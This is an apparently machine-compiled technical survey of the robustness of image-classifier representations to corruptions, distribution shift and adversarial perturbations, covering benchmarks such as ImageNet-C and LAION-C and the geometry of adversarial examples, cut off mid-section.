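# Robustness of learned representations to corruptions, adversarial perturbations and distribution shift

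## What is a learned representation, and what does it mean for one to be robust?

A learned representation is the vector of numbers that a trained network computes from an input before it produces an output. Robustness is the ability to keep working when something changes. The change may be in an individual input, as when a photograph is blurred, in the whole population of inputs, as when a model is deployed in another country, or in the correct answer for an input that looks the same as before. Researchers have studied these cases in largely separate literatures and called success in all of them "robustness", although a model can succeed in one and fail completely in another.

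An image classifier has two parts. The encoder, written φ, takes an image x and computes the representation z = φ(x). The head, written g, predicts a label from z, so the whole classifier is f(x) = g(φ(x)). In ResNet-50, a widely used image network, about 150,000 pixel values typically go into the encoder and 2,048 numbers, called features, come out. The head uses a single linear layer to compute one weighted sum of the features per class, then picks the class with the highest sum. Training adjusts the encoder and head together until the predictions match the labels, so the features are whatever helped with prediction rather than anything designed by hand. In *Representation Learning*, an early survey of the field, Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012) gave a practical criterion for a good representation: it works well as input to a supervised predictor.

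A classifier f might predict from a chest X-ray whether the patient has pneumonia. Its training data come from a joint distribution P(x, y), the probability of each image x occurring together with each label y, given one hospital's patients, machine and doctors. Developers collect pairs (x, y), split them at random, train on one part and test on the other. Because the split is random, training and test pairs are independent draws from the same P, or "i.i.d." (independent and identically distributed). Accuracy on the test part estimates only clean accuracy, Pr[f(x) = y] for pairs from P.

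P may no longer hold once the classifier is in use. In *Beyond generalization*, a philosophical analysis of robustness, Freiesleben and Grote (2023) observe that developers justify the assumption that it still holds mainly by domain knowledge, because checking it statistically on high-dimensional data requires vast datasets. In *Causality matters in medical imaging*, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) note that images in the clinic arrive without confirmed labels, so a hospital may be unable to detect a fall in accuracy.

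Five things could go wrong with the X-ray classifier. The machine's detector could age and add noise to the images. Someone who profits from a wrong diagnosis could alter the pixels very slightly to cause one. A second hospital with a different scanner could adopt the software. An outbreak could make pneumonia much more common. A health authority could revise the diagnostic criterion, so that images just like last year's get a different label.

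### Robust in what respect, and to what?

Freiesleben and Grote define robustness as a relation with four entries. The robustness target is the thing that should stay stable, and the modifier is the thing that changes. The domain is the range of changes under consideration, and the tolerance is how much the target may move. In symbols, a target T is robust to a modifier M over a domain D with tolerance α if and only if

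for all m in D: d(T, T | do(M = m)) ≤ α

Here d measures distance, and do(M = m) means setting the modifier to the value m and leaving the rest alone. (In domain adaptation, "target" means the distribution on which a model has to work, so the longer name "robustness target" avoids confusion.) For the X-ray classifier, the entries might be accuracy, the scanner, three named scanner models and two percentage points. Specifying these entries turns "the classifier is robust" into a claim a hospital can test.

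Whether a classifier counts as robust can depend on which measure has to stay stable. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (2018), Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues trained a classifier to detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, in chest X-rays. As a control, they pasted onto each test image a patch made from another, unmodified X-ray. Accuracy fell only slightly, from 94.9% to 92.1%. But the AUROC, the probability that a random diseased image scores higher than a random healthy one, fell from 0.937 to 0.539, close to the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

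A robustness claim that leaves out the domain is impossible to satisfy. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) reports that the existing European standard on the robustness of neural networks describes robustness as maintaining performance under any circumstances. No model does that, and Freiesleben and Grote point to the no-free-lunch theorems of learning theory, by which some distribution always exists where performance drops. The EU's AI Act leaves out the tolerance. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of robustness but, as Tamponi and colleagues complain, gives neither metrics nor thresholds.

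The words "for all" also make the definition strict. If two of the three scanners don't hurt the classifier's performance but the third lowers it by ten points, the classifier is not robust over that domain, even if the third scanner is rarely used.

Ordinary usage has remained looser than this definition. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, noted that many papers used "robustness" to mean resistance to adversarial attack. *A Systematic Review of Robustness in Deep Learning for Computer Vision* (2021) found that a mathematical definition was largely missing from the research and that authors often conflated different kinds of robustness. Pichler and Tagliaferri (2026), in *Robust Classification in ML*, still took stability under small input perturbations as the common understanding. *Sustainability of Open-Source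 Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (2026) used a wider sense, with "specified changes" and an acceptable tolerance, which is close to the four-entry definition. That definition does not settle which sense is right, but two people who fill in its entries differently are making different claims.

### Three quantities

In practice researchers fill in the form in three main ways, and each has its own formula. The simplest averages over random alterations. Let C be a collection of corruptions, such as noise and blur of various kinds, with probabilities that approximate how often each occurs. Hendrycks and Dietterich's corruption robustness is then

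average-case accuracy = E over c from C of Pr[f(c(x)) = y], with (x, y) from P

The choice of corruption c does not depend on the model. Averaging over corruptions also lets good performance on easy ones offset poor performance on hard ones, so a model can score well and still fail completely on one kind of blur.

The adversarial version replaces the average over alterations with the worst case. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, fix a set S of allowed perturbations δ, for instance all those that change no pixel by more than some small ε. For each input separately they then take the perturbation that does the most harm. They write this with a loss function. With right-or-wrong scoring in its place it becomes

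worst-case accuracy = E over (x, y) from P of min over δ in S of 1{f(x + δ) = y}

where 1{…} equals 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong. An image counts only if every allowed perturbation leaves it correctly classified.

Measured robustness depends on whether the minimum over perturbations is taken outside or inside the probability. Hendrycks and Dietterich, describing the popular formulation, put it outside, which means the same perturbation is applied to every image. Suppose there are two X-rays, and one perturbation makes the classifier fail only on the first while another makes it fail only on the second. Accuracy is 50% with the minimum outside but zero with it inside, because an attacker can then choose a different perturbation for each image. Finlayson and colleagues attacked their X-ray classifier in this second way, with full access to the network, and its accuracy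 fell from 94.9% to 0%. People could not see the difference in the images.

As *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) explains, worst-case accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy under any other way of choosing alterations from S, including random choice. The bound does not apply to alterations outside S. For most common corruptions, nobody has a mathematical description of the set of plausible alterations, so there is no S to take the minimum over.

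The remaining quantity drops the altered inputs and draws new pairs from a new distribution Q:

shifted accuracy = Pr[f(x) = y], with (x, y) from Q

This formula differs from clean accuracy only in replacing P with Q, but it covers a wider range of changes than corruptions and adversarial perturbations. Those modify an image that already has a label, and their formulas assume the label still applies, although enough noise will hide any pneumonia. Under Q, the patients are different people, the share who are sick may differ, and the rule that assigns the labels may have changed. Formally, a corruption is a special case of Q, since blurring every image in P also produces a new distribution. But a tester can compare each blurred image with its sharp original and know that the blur caused the error. Images from a new hospital have no matching originals, so the tester can't isolate the cause this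 way.

A classifier's robustness to simple image changes, such as a change of brightness, seems to be poor evidence of its robustness to a change of scanner. Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, on a case almost identical to the running example. They trained 18 pneumonia classifiers on X-rays from one of two scanners and tested them on X-rays from the other, with the age groups and the share of pneumonia matched. They also altered images from the training scanner in five standard ways: gamma, contrast, brightness, sharpness and blur. On the Philips scanner, performance consistently dropped more than the alterations suggested. On the other scanner, performance rose, which the alterations also failed to predict. Across all the classifiers, the best of the five alterations had a correlation of 0.30 with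 the real change in performance. Images from a generative model, which redrew each X-ray as if the other scanner had taken it, reached 0.93. The comparison somewhat favoured the generative model, because it had trained on images from both scanners and each alteration was tested at only one strength.

Sivakumar, Ferraro and Gokhale (2026), in *Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone*, argue that current evaluation is stuck at two extremes, tiny perturbations and large dataset shifts, and they generate test images that fall between them. A language model edits a caption such as "a photo of a dragonfly", an image generator draws the new scene, and an object detector confirms that the dragonfly is still there. The program then keeps the image on which a ResNet-50 performs worst. After three rounds, the dragonfly sits on a porcelain teacup among tiny orbiting planets.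 The accuracy of image classifiers fell by about 45%. Because the program selects images adversarially, that figure is a poor guide to accuracy on an unusual photograph picked at random.

### Stability and usefulness

All three quantities score the whole classifier. For the representation inside it, two properties need separate names. Stability means that the vector moves little when the input changes, so that ‖φ(c(x)) − φ(x)‖ is small. The distance needs a yardstick, such as the typical distance between the vectors of two different patients. Otherwise one could shrink every vector a thousandfold, enlarge the head's weights to match, and appear a thousand times more stable with identical predictions. Usefulness means that some head works well on the vectors:

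usefulness on Q = max over heads g of Pr[g(φ(x)) = y], with (x, y) from Q

where g usually ranges over linear heads.

An encoder that returns the same vector for every X-ray is perfectly stable and useless, but a classification head on top of it can still have high accuracy. In Stammel and colleagues' Philips test set, 121 of the 6,179 images show pneumonia. Any head on a constant encoder must give the same answer for every image, and "no pneumonia" is correct for 98% of them. Stammel and colleagues report average precision, which is higher when images with pneumonia are ranked above those without, and the constant encoder scores about 0.02 on that measure.

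*Rethinking Robustness in Machine Learning* (Carvalho, Jiménez Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025) counts a model whose output never changes as robust by definition, since it cannot react to any shift. In the paper's simulation, a classifier always predicts 0 while the share of 1s among the true labels rises from none to all. Its accuracy falls from 100% to 0% although its behaviour stays the same, and they conclude that accuracy conflates stability with performance on the task. Their own measure needs no labels, because it compares a model's probabilistic outputs on the original and the shifted data, and the constant classifier gets the maximum score. Freiesleben and Grote, by contrast, hold that analysing a model's robustness makes sense only once it generalises adequately under its training conditions. The disagreement is partly about what "robust" means, but it does show that we can't recommend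 a model on its stability score alone, or tell from a drop in accuracy alone whether the model is unstable or the labels have changed.

A representation can also be useful without being stable. Suppose one entry of z tracks overall brightness and the new scanner produces brighter images. Every vector then moves, perhaps a long way, but a head that gives this entry zero weight predicts as before. Even if the old head did rely on brightness, a new head fitted to some labelled images from the new hospital could correct for the change. But no head can recover information that the encoder has discarded, so when a classifier fails on Q, it matters whether a different head could succeed.

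An encoder that is too stable can discard information that a task needs. One that removes all fine texture will tolerate sensor noise, but it may also lose the faint markings that reveal an early infection. Bengio and colleagues distinguish invariant features, which discard variation, from features that keep the different sources of variation separate. Because it is often hard to know in advance which variation will matter, and an encoder may have to serve several tasks, they recommend discarding as little information as is practical.

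Keeping information also carries a risk. *Optimal Representations for Covariate Shift* (2022) proves that a learned representation can do much worse than a constant one on some new domains. The encoder may map an unfamiliar input to a region that no training input reached, where the training data did not determine the head's prediction. If almost all of a domain's inputs are like this, the loss can be close to the worst possible. The proof constructs these domains deliberately and does not estimate how often they occur in practice.

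### Where the five changes belong

The labelling rule is the criterion for assigning a label to a patient. It can stay fixed while P(y|x), the probability of the label given the image, changes. For example, if a shadow is four times as common among pneumonia patients as among others, and 2% of patients have pneumonia, a patient with the shadow has about an 8% chance of having it. If an outbreak raises the share of patients with pneumonia to 20%, that chance rises to 50%, although doctors still use the same criterion. A change in the criterion itself is harder to deal with. Unless one knows how the labels changed, Castro and colleagues see no clear remedy other than recalibrating the labels or annotating images again.

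Real events usually change several things at once. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) lists three differences between two large American chest X-ray collections, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR: the scanners, the prevalence of disease and the population. A new disease in a pandemic can change the images as well as how many people are sick, which is why *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) classifies it as a change in the inputs. Researchers can isolate one change, as *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) does by resampling a test set to vary only the share of pneumonia or only the share of scans from one machine. The table describes each of the five changes in isolation, so its outbreak is of the familiar disease rather than a new one.

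| Change | Who or what chooses it | Acts on | Does the labelling rule survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | The physics of the detector, without reference to the model | Single images | Yes |
| Crafted perturbation | An adversary who aims at this model | Single images | Yes |
| New hospital's scanner | Whoever buys the equipment | The population of images | Yes |
| Outbreak | The spread of the disease | The population, through the share of sick patients | Yes, but P(y\|x) moves |
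| Revised criterion | A health authority | The population, through its labels | No |

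## How well do representations withstand noise, blur and other corruptions?

A classifier's average accuracy under corruption depends on which corruptions are averaged. The usual set is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich made by altering the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. It includes three kinds of noise (Gaussian, shot, impulse), four kinds of blur (defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom), four weather effects (snow, frost, fog, brightness) and four digital effects (contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression). Each of the 15 corruptions has five severities, so every photograph has 75 altered versions, all with the original label. Some corruptions also vary between images at the same severity. For example, each image gets its own fog cloud.

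Developers are not supposed to train on these 15 corruptions, because the benchmark is meant to estimate how well a classifier handles corruptions it was not prepared for. They may use any other training images, the usual crops and mirror images, and other distortions such as uniform noise. The benchmark provides four extra corruptions for tuning, including speckle noise and spatter.

### Corruption error

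Let err(s, c) be the share of images that a classifier gets wrong under corruption c at severity s, and err(clean) the share it gets wrong on unaltered images. Fog hides objects more than a change of brightness does, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divide by the errors of AlexNet, an image network from 2012. The corruption error is

CE(c) = Σₛ err(s, c) / Σₛ err_AlexNet(s, c)

with both sums over the five severities. The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of CE(c) over the 15 corruptions. AlexNet scores 100% by construction, and lower is better. The relative corruption error subtracts the clean error first, so that it measures how much accuracy a classifier loses:

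relative CE(c) = Σₛ [err(s, c) − err(clean)] / Σₛ [err_AlexNet(s, c) − err_AlexNet(clean)]

Suppose AlexNet misclassifies 43% of clean images and 80% of corrupted ones, averaged over the severities, while a newer model misclassifies 24% and 40%. The newer model's corruption error is 40/80 = 50%, and its relative corruption error is (40 − 24)/(80 − 43) = 16/37, or about 43%. It is better on both measures. If it instead misclassified 62% of corrupted images, its corruption error would be about 78% and its relative corruption error 38/37, or about 103%. It would still beat AlexNet on corrupted images, but only because its clean error is lower.

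ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7% but a relative mCE of 105.0%, from which Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness in itself had barely changed between AlexNet and ResNet. However, relative mCE somewhat penalizes accurate models because they have more accuracy to lose. ResNet-50 classifies 76% of clean images correctly, compared with about 57% for AlexNet. Clean accuracy alone doesn't determine relative mCE, since ResNeXt-50, a related architecture with nearly the same clean error as ResNet-50, had a relative mCE of 88.6%.

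The larger ResNeXt-101 reached 80.1%, and Hendrycks and Dietterich expected further gains from larger models. But *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023), which tested many more networks, found that robustness does not necessarily grow with model or dataset size, and that large models gain little for the extra computation. Training methods also matter. *Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports that a modern training recipe with stronger augmentation lowers ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7% to 66.5%, and that ConvNeXt-base, a newer network, reaches 53.6%.

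A companion benchmark, ImageNet-P, measures whether predictions stay the same, whether or not they are correct, over short sequences in which an image changes slightly from frame to frame. When the scale of the image changed, a ResNet-18's prediction changed between neighbouring frames 15.6% of the time. VGG networks, an older family, are less accurate than ResNets on corrupted images, but their predictions can be as steady or steadier on these sequences.

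### What corruption does to the vectors

*Mint* (Bao, Deng and He, 2025) examines the image encoder of CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on images and their captions. CLIP also has a text encoder, and the two are trained to give an image and its caption similar vectors, or embeddings, all of length 1. CLIP can classify images without a separately trained head. The text encoder turns "a photo of a dog", "a photo of a boat" and so on into vectors, and CLIP predicts the class whose vector is most similar to the image's.

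Write z̄ for the average embedding of all images and z̄_c for the average embedding of class c. Then

inter-class variance = average over classes c of ‖z̄_c − z̄‖²

intra-class variance = average over classes c of [the mean of ‖z − z̄_c‖² over the images in c]

Between-class variance is large when the classes lie far apart, and within-class variance is small when each class is compact. Bao and colleagues found that both shrank as severity increased, under every corruption they tried, which they call variance collapse. The representations of images became more alike whether or not the images belonged to the same class.

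They prove a theorem about a simplified encoder with two equally common classes. Inside this encoder, each image is a vector with four blocks:

- The class block is +μ for one class and −μ for the other.
- The irrelevant block, for things like background, has d_irr random entries of +1 or −1.
- The shift block is sδ, the same for every image, where s is the severity of the corruption.
- The noise block has d_noise random entries of +s or −s.

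The encoder then rescales the whole vector to length 1. As the number of images grows,

inter-class variance → ‖μ‖² / L

intra-class variance → (d_irr + s² d_noise) / L

where L = ‖μ‖² + d_irr + s²‖δ‖² + s² d_noise

Severity appears only in the denominator of the inter-class variance, so this variance always falls as severity rises. The intra-class variance also falls if ‖δ‖² > (d_noise / d_irr)‖μ‖², meaning that the part of the corruption common to all images is large enough compared with the random part. Because the representation's length is fixed, anything the corruption adds reduces the share of squared length left for everything else. With ‖μ‖² = d_irr = 10, ‖δ‖² = 20 and d_noise = 5, both variances are 0.5 on clean images. At severity s = 2, the inter-class variance is 0.08 and the intra-class variance is 0.25, while the shift common to all images accounts for two thirds of the squared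 length.

Bao and colleagues then compared variance with accuracy on CIFAR-100-C, which applies the same 15 corruptions to small images in 100 classes. Inter-class variance had a correlation of 0.98 with accuracy over 76 settings (15 corruptions at five severities, plus the clean images).

That is a very tight relation, but it doesn't establish that the collapse causes the errors. Greater severity lowers accuracy and both variances together. Even intra-class variance, whose fall ought to help if anything, had a correlation of 0.86. And in the theorem's simplified encoder the class block survives at every severity, so a head that read only this block would never make a mistake. Errors arise there only if the head also gives weight to the other blocks. So the theorem explains why the vectors bunch together, and leaves open how far a real encoder loses the information about the class or merely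 swamps it. (Mint itself is a method that adapts the encoder by pushing the class averages apart again.)

In *Uniformity First*, Adachi, Yamaguchi and Hamagami (2025) think that embeddings lose information when images are corrupted. They tested a CLIP model trained on LAION, a huge collection of captioned images from the web. Its accuracy was 67.0% on ImageNet but averaged 23.1% on ImageNet-C, ranging from 54.8% under changed brightness to 6.0% under Gaussian noise. *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a similar average for CLIP, 25.7%. Adachi and colleagues also measured how unevenly the embeddings spread over the sphere, which earlier work had linked to how much information about the input they lose. Unevenness was 0.51 for clean photographs, 0.72 for corrupted ones and 0.50 for ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions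 of the same kinds of object. Corruption therefore made the embeddings less evenly spread, while unfamiliar styles had almost no effect. Naming the corruption in the text, as in "a photo of a dog corrupted by fog", didn't improve accuracy, which was 22.7%.

Corruptions appear to affect deeper layers more than shallow ones. Yang and colleagues divided the change in each feature of a ResNet-18 by the change in the image, and counted the feature as robust if the ratio stayed below a threshold. The share of robust features fell with depth. They also kept either the more stable or the less stable half of the network's earliest features, set the others to zero, and fitted new linear heads on clean images. With the more stable half, the gap between clean and corrupted accuracy was much narrower. Low clean accuracy can also narrow this gap, so comparing accuracy on the corrupted images would give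 stronger evidence.

### When augmentation helps

The most common remedy is data augmentation, which means training on randomly altered copies of the images with the labels unchanged. The network is trained to give the same answer for an image and its altered copies, so it learns to rely less on whatever the alterations change. AugMix applies several ordinary image operations to copies of a photograph and blends the results. Patch Gaussian adds Gaussian noise to a square patch of the image.

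Developers normally follow the rule of leaving the 15 test corruptions out of their augmentations. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, argue that this isn't enough. They trained networks on images overlaid with several shifted copies of themselves, which look a lot like motion blur. These networks did much better on motion blur than one trained on clean images, even though none of their training images had motion blur. Networks trained with colour changes did not improve on it.

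To measure such resemblance, they describe an alteration t by the average displacement it causes in the representation:

f(t) = average over images x of [φ(t(x)) − φ(x)]

Here φ is the encoder of a network trained without the augmentations under study. The distance from an augmentation method to a corruption is then the distance from the *closest* of many sampled augmentations:

distance = min over sampled augmentations a of ‖f(a) − f̄‖

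where f̄ is the average of f over samples of the corruption. They take the minimum because rare examples turn out to be enough. When Mintun and colleagues trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, the error on impulse noise stayed low until its share of the mixture was almost zero. An average over all the augmentations would have missed this.

One study tested 512 augmentation schemes, one for every subset of nine basic operations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, though not for brightness, the rank correlation between a network's error and the distance from its augmented training images to the corrupted ones was above 0.6. Networks therefore tended to do better on a corruption when some of their training images resembled it.

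If augmentations help because they resemble the test corruptions, the gains should shrink on corruptions that resemble neither the augmentations nor those in ImageNet-C. Mintun and colleagues created 30 new corruptions and kept the ten least similar to ImageNet-C, setting severities so that an ordinary ResNet-50 had about the same error rate on both sets. The table gives error rates and, in brackets, the improvement over the ordinary network in percentage points.

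| Augmentation | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on the dissimilar set |
|---|---|---|
| Default only | 58.1% | 57.7% |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% (3.1) | 55.7% (2.0) |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% (8.8) | 56.6% (1.1) |
| AugMix | 49.2% (8.9) | 52.4% (5.3) |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% (17.1) | 48.3% (9.4) |

Patch Gaussian and AugMix perform equally well on ImageNet-C, but on a new set of corruptions Patch Gaussian loses nearly all of its advantage, while AugMix keeps more than half. Networks whose robustness came from something other than augmentation showed no consistent decline on the new set, which suggests that it isn't simply harder.

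The broader methods probably keep more of their advantage because a wide variety of alterations is more likely to include something close to a new corruption. Adding many dissimilar augmentations also raised the error much less than adding a few similar ones lowered it. It is less certain how much of the advantage is lost on dissimilar corruptions. In Yang and colleagues' more recent comparison, AugMix has an mCE of 72.8% on ImageNet-C and 74.8% on the dissimilar set, against 76.7% and 79.4% for a plain ResNet-50, so its advantage is smaller but carries over in full.

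### Corruptions that are already on the web

Developers can be sure they are following the rule against training on the test corruptions only if they know what is in their training data. Models such as CLIP learn from hundreds of millions of web images, many of them blurred, noisy or heavily compressed. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched the LAION collection for the corruptions in ImageNet-C and easily found matching images. A web-trained model may therefore do well on ImageNet-C because its training data included similar images.

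They built a replacement from six distortions that they considered too artificial to be common on the web. They applied each at five levels to ImageNet photographs from 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat and chair, which gave more than 130,000 test images.

| Distortion | What it does | Best person | EVA-G | ViT-H before fine-tuning | ViT-H after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each tile of the image with another picture of similar colour | 58.0% | 48.8% | 45.2% | 80.6% |
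| Vertical Lines | Redraws the image in short, bent line segments | 55.3% | 53.6% | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Glitched | Shifts regions sideways and separates the colour channels | 78.7% | 70.8% | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Luminance Checkerboard | Brightens and darkens the cells of a grid in alternation | 63.4% | 97.2% | 88.2% | 97.8% |
| Geometric Shapes | Covers the image with squares, circles and stars | 40.4% | 81.0% | 64.4% | 89.8% |
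| Stickers | Pastes small patches of other photographs over the image | 35.7% | 53.4% | 24.6% | 67.4% |

To check that LAION-C's distortions are new, Li and colleagues used the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the average and spread of two image collections, here in CLIP's feature space. LAION's distance is about 70 from LAION-C and about 40 from ImageNet-C. This supports the claim that LAION-C is less like typical web images. It is weaker evidence that LAION contains no similar images, because FID compares whole collections, and Mintun and colleagues' mixture experiment suggests that a small share of similar training images can be enough to improve robustness. Models also perform worse on LAION-C, but this doesn't show that its distortions are new, because familiar distortions can also be difficult.

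Li and colleagues tested 58 vision models and 19 students on images with six kinds of distortion. Each student saw 600 images, with 2.5 seconds to look at each one and two seconds to choose a class. Averaged over the six distortions, the best model, a large vision transformer called EVA-G, got 67.5% right, and the average student got 47.0%. Each student saw only two of the distortions, so the best human score, 55.2%, combines the top student's result on each distortion. Two general-purpose models from 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored 54.1% and 50.2% on a subset of the images.

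In earlier studies, people easily outperformed models. EVA-G now does worse than people on Mosaic, Vertical Lines and Glitched but far better on the other three. It may not be recognising objects the way people do. At the highest level of Stickers, the patches cover about 92% of the object, and Li and colleagues suspect that models infer the class from the visible background. A classifier that relies on the background does well on this test but would presumably fail when an object appears in an unusual setting, such as a boat in a car park. People and models also tended to fail on different images, with agreement between their errors ranging from 0.15 to 0.45, where 0 is chance and 1 means identical mistakes.

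The last two columns of the table show the effect of training on the distortions. Li and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-H, another vision transformer, pretrained on LAION, on about 336,000 ImageNet training images with the same six distortions. Accuracy rose from 51.2% to 93.6% on Vertical Lines and from 24.6% to 67.4% on Stickers, and barely changed on clean images. The exact size of the Stickers gain is uncertain because their breakdown by level gives different averages, about 45% before and 61% after. They fine-tuned the model to show that the distorted images still contain enough information to classify, and they advise against training on LAION-C for any other purpose.

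It also means that nobody can interpret a corruption score without knowing what the training data contained. The architecture and test images were the same before and after, but a reader who saw only the second set of scores would have concluded that the model was exceptionally robust.

Exposure to corrupted images during training doesn't alone guarantee a good score, however. The CLIP model that Adachi and colleagues tested was also trained on LAION, which presumably includes many noisy and blurred photographs, yet it scored only 23.1% on ImageNet-C. Many of the web-trained models in Li and colleagues' comparison were trained further on ImageNet labels.

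### Models that answer questions about images

Recent vision-language models connect an image encoder to a language model and answer questions in words. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 of these models, with 4 to 30 billion parameters, on 49 image alterations at up to three severities, for a total of 133 settings. On MMBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about images, the nine models in the main comparison got 85% to 91% right with clean images, and most mild alterations lowered their accuracy by no more than a percentage point. A few alterations caused much larger drops, especially strong upsampling (a way of resizing the image) and elastic distortion. Each model lost 26 to 34 points in its worst setting.

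The visible severity of a corruption was a poor predictor of how much accuracy fell. Severe darkening lowered accuracy by 1.6 points on average, while mild frosted-glass blur, which is barely noticeable, lowered it by 8.1, more than stronger versions of the same blur did. Saxena and colleagues suggest that this is because the encoders cut an image into small patches and glass blur rearranges the pixels inside them, but they did not test this explanation. Turning the image upside down lowered accuracy by 10.3 points, though this may overstate the models' weakness, since a flip can change the right answer to a question about positions.

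Saxena and colleagues also report mean corruption errors, and Qwen3-VL-30B has the best on MMBench, 62.9%. This figure isn't comparable to ResNeXt-101's 62.2% on ImageNet-C, because Saxena and colleagues divide by the errors of Gemma-3-12B instead of AlexNet's.

Severity also predicted accuracy poorly in *Beyond Feature Fidelity* (2026), which tested a multimodal model on GQA, another set of questions about images. Accuracy stayed between 55% and 61% under five corruptions at three severities, and it rose with severity under overexposure, from 56.8% to 60.5%.

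Accuracy can change little even when many answers change. In *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, Sui, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 13 models on 849 questions under 19 corruptions at five severities. Accuracy fell by 4.0 to 11.5 points across models, but 23% of right answers became wrong and 10% of wrong answers became right. Some of the corrections are probably lucky guesses, since the questions are multiple-choice. Sui and colleagues chose questions on which three small models changed their answers under corruption, so the rates would be lower on an ordinary set of questions.

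Qwen2.5-VL had the best clean accuracy of the models tested but lost the most accuracy under corruption. Accuracy and robustness were only weakly correlated in a separate benchmark of 14 corruptions on seven question sets, cited in *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026).

Some benchmark questions can be answered without the image. When Saxena and colleagues removed the images, accuracy fell by 46.7 points on MMBench but by only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro, a harder set that depends more on reasoning. Qwen3-VL-4B lost 7.1 points on MMMU-Pro and did slightly better with corrupted images than with clean ones. A model that hardly uses the image loses little accuracy when the image is corrupted, so Saxena and colleagues divide each drop in accuracy by the amount that the clean image contributes. On MMMU-Pro, strong zoom blur removed 77.6% of that contribution.

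## Why do small adversarial perturbations work, and how is resistance to them tested?

Unlike most corruptions that badly lower a classifier's accuracy, adversarial perturbations are usually hard to see, even when they reduce accuracy to zero, as they did for Finlayson and colleagues' X-ray classifier. Such small changes can have a large effect because an attacker can work out whether to raise or lower each pixel's value, and because an image has many pixels.

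### What the attacker may do

A threat model fixes what the attacker may change, what the attacker knows and what counts as success. The limit on the change is usually a norm, which sums up the size of the perturbation δ in one number. Two norms are common:

‖δ‖∞ = the largest change to any single pixel value

‖δ‖₂ = √(Σᵢ δᵢ²), the ordinary straight-line length

Researchers scale pixel values to run from 0 to 1, and ordinary image files store them in steps of 1/255, so a max-norm (ℓ∞) limit of 8/255 lets the attacker change every value by up to eight steps. An ℓ₂ limit of 0.5 instead restricts the perturbation's Euclidean length. The two limits allow different perturbations, so a figure for adversarial robustness means little without its norm and limit. For example, a 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 values. Changing all of them by 8/255 gives a perturbation of length 1.74, well over the ℓ₂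 limit, while changing a single value by 0.4 respects the ℓ₂ limit but is about 13 times the max-norm limit.

A white-box attacker knows the network's weights and can compute gradients through it. A black-box attacker can only submit images and read the outputs. Attackers who cannot query the target at all have to build the perturbation on a substitute. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker with full access to one substitute system and none to the target. Attacks built this way still got past many defences that clean up an image before classifying it. An untargeted attack succeeds if it causes any wrong answer, while a targeted attack has to cause a particular wrong answer, which is harder.

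### How close the nearest error is

Suppose a linear classifier is given many noisy copies of a 224 × 224 colour image, each made by adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ = 0.1 to all 150,528 of the image's values, and it gets 1% of the copies wrong.

A linear classifier has a flat decision boundary, so only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can cause an error. That part is a single Gaussian number with standard deviation 0.1, however many pixels there are. A Gaussian number lies more than 2.33 standard deviations above its mean 1% of the time, so the boundary must be 2.33 × 0.1 = 0.233 away from the original image. In general,

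d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

where μ is the error rate in noise, assumed to be below one half, and Φ⁻¹(μ) is the value that a standard Gaussian number falls below with probability μ.

The noise has a typical length of σ√n = 0.1 × √150,528 = 38.8, much longer than 0.233, but nearly all of it runs parallel to the boundary and has no effect. A perturbation aimed straight at the boundary can be 167 times shorter. If it is spread evenly over the image, each value changes by 0.0006, less than a sixth of the smallest step in an image file. The gap is this large because the image has so many dimensions. With three values instead of 150,528, typical noise would have a length of 0.17, shorter than the distance to the boundary.

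Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, concluded from this geometry that adversarial examples are unsurprising. Networks make mistakes on noisy images, and if their boundaries were flat, those mistakes would imply errors very close to the clean image. To test whether real networks behave this way, the researchers took several networks trained on ImageNet or on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They found the noise level at which a network misclassified 1% of an image's noisy copies, then searched for the nearest error with a gradient-based attack. For most images, the distance to the nearest error it found was close to what a flat boundary would predict.

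The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality applies to a decision boundary of any shape. If a classifier gets a share μ of the noisy copies of an input wrong, at least half of all the noisy copies lie within a distance −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. Here σ is the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

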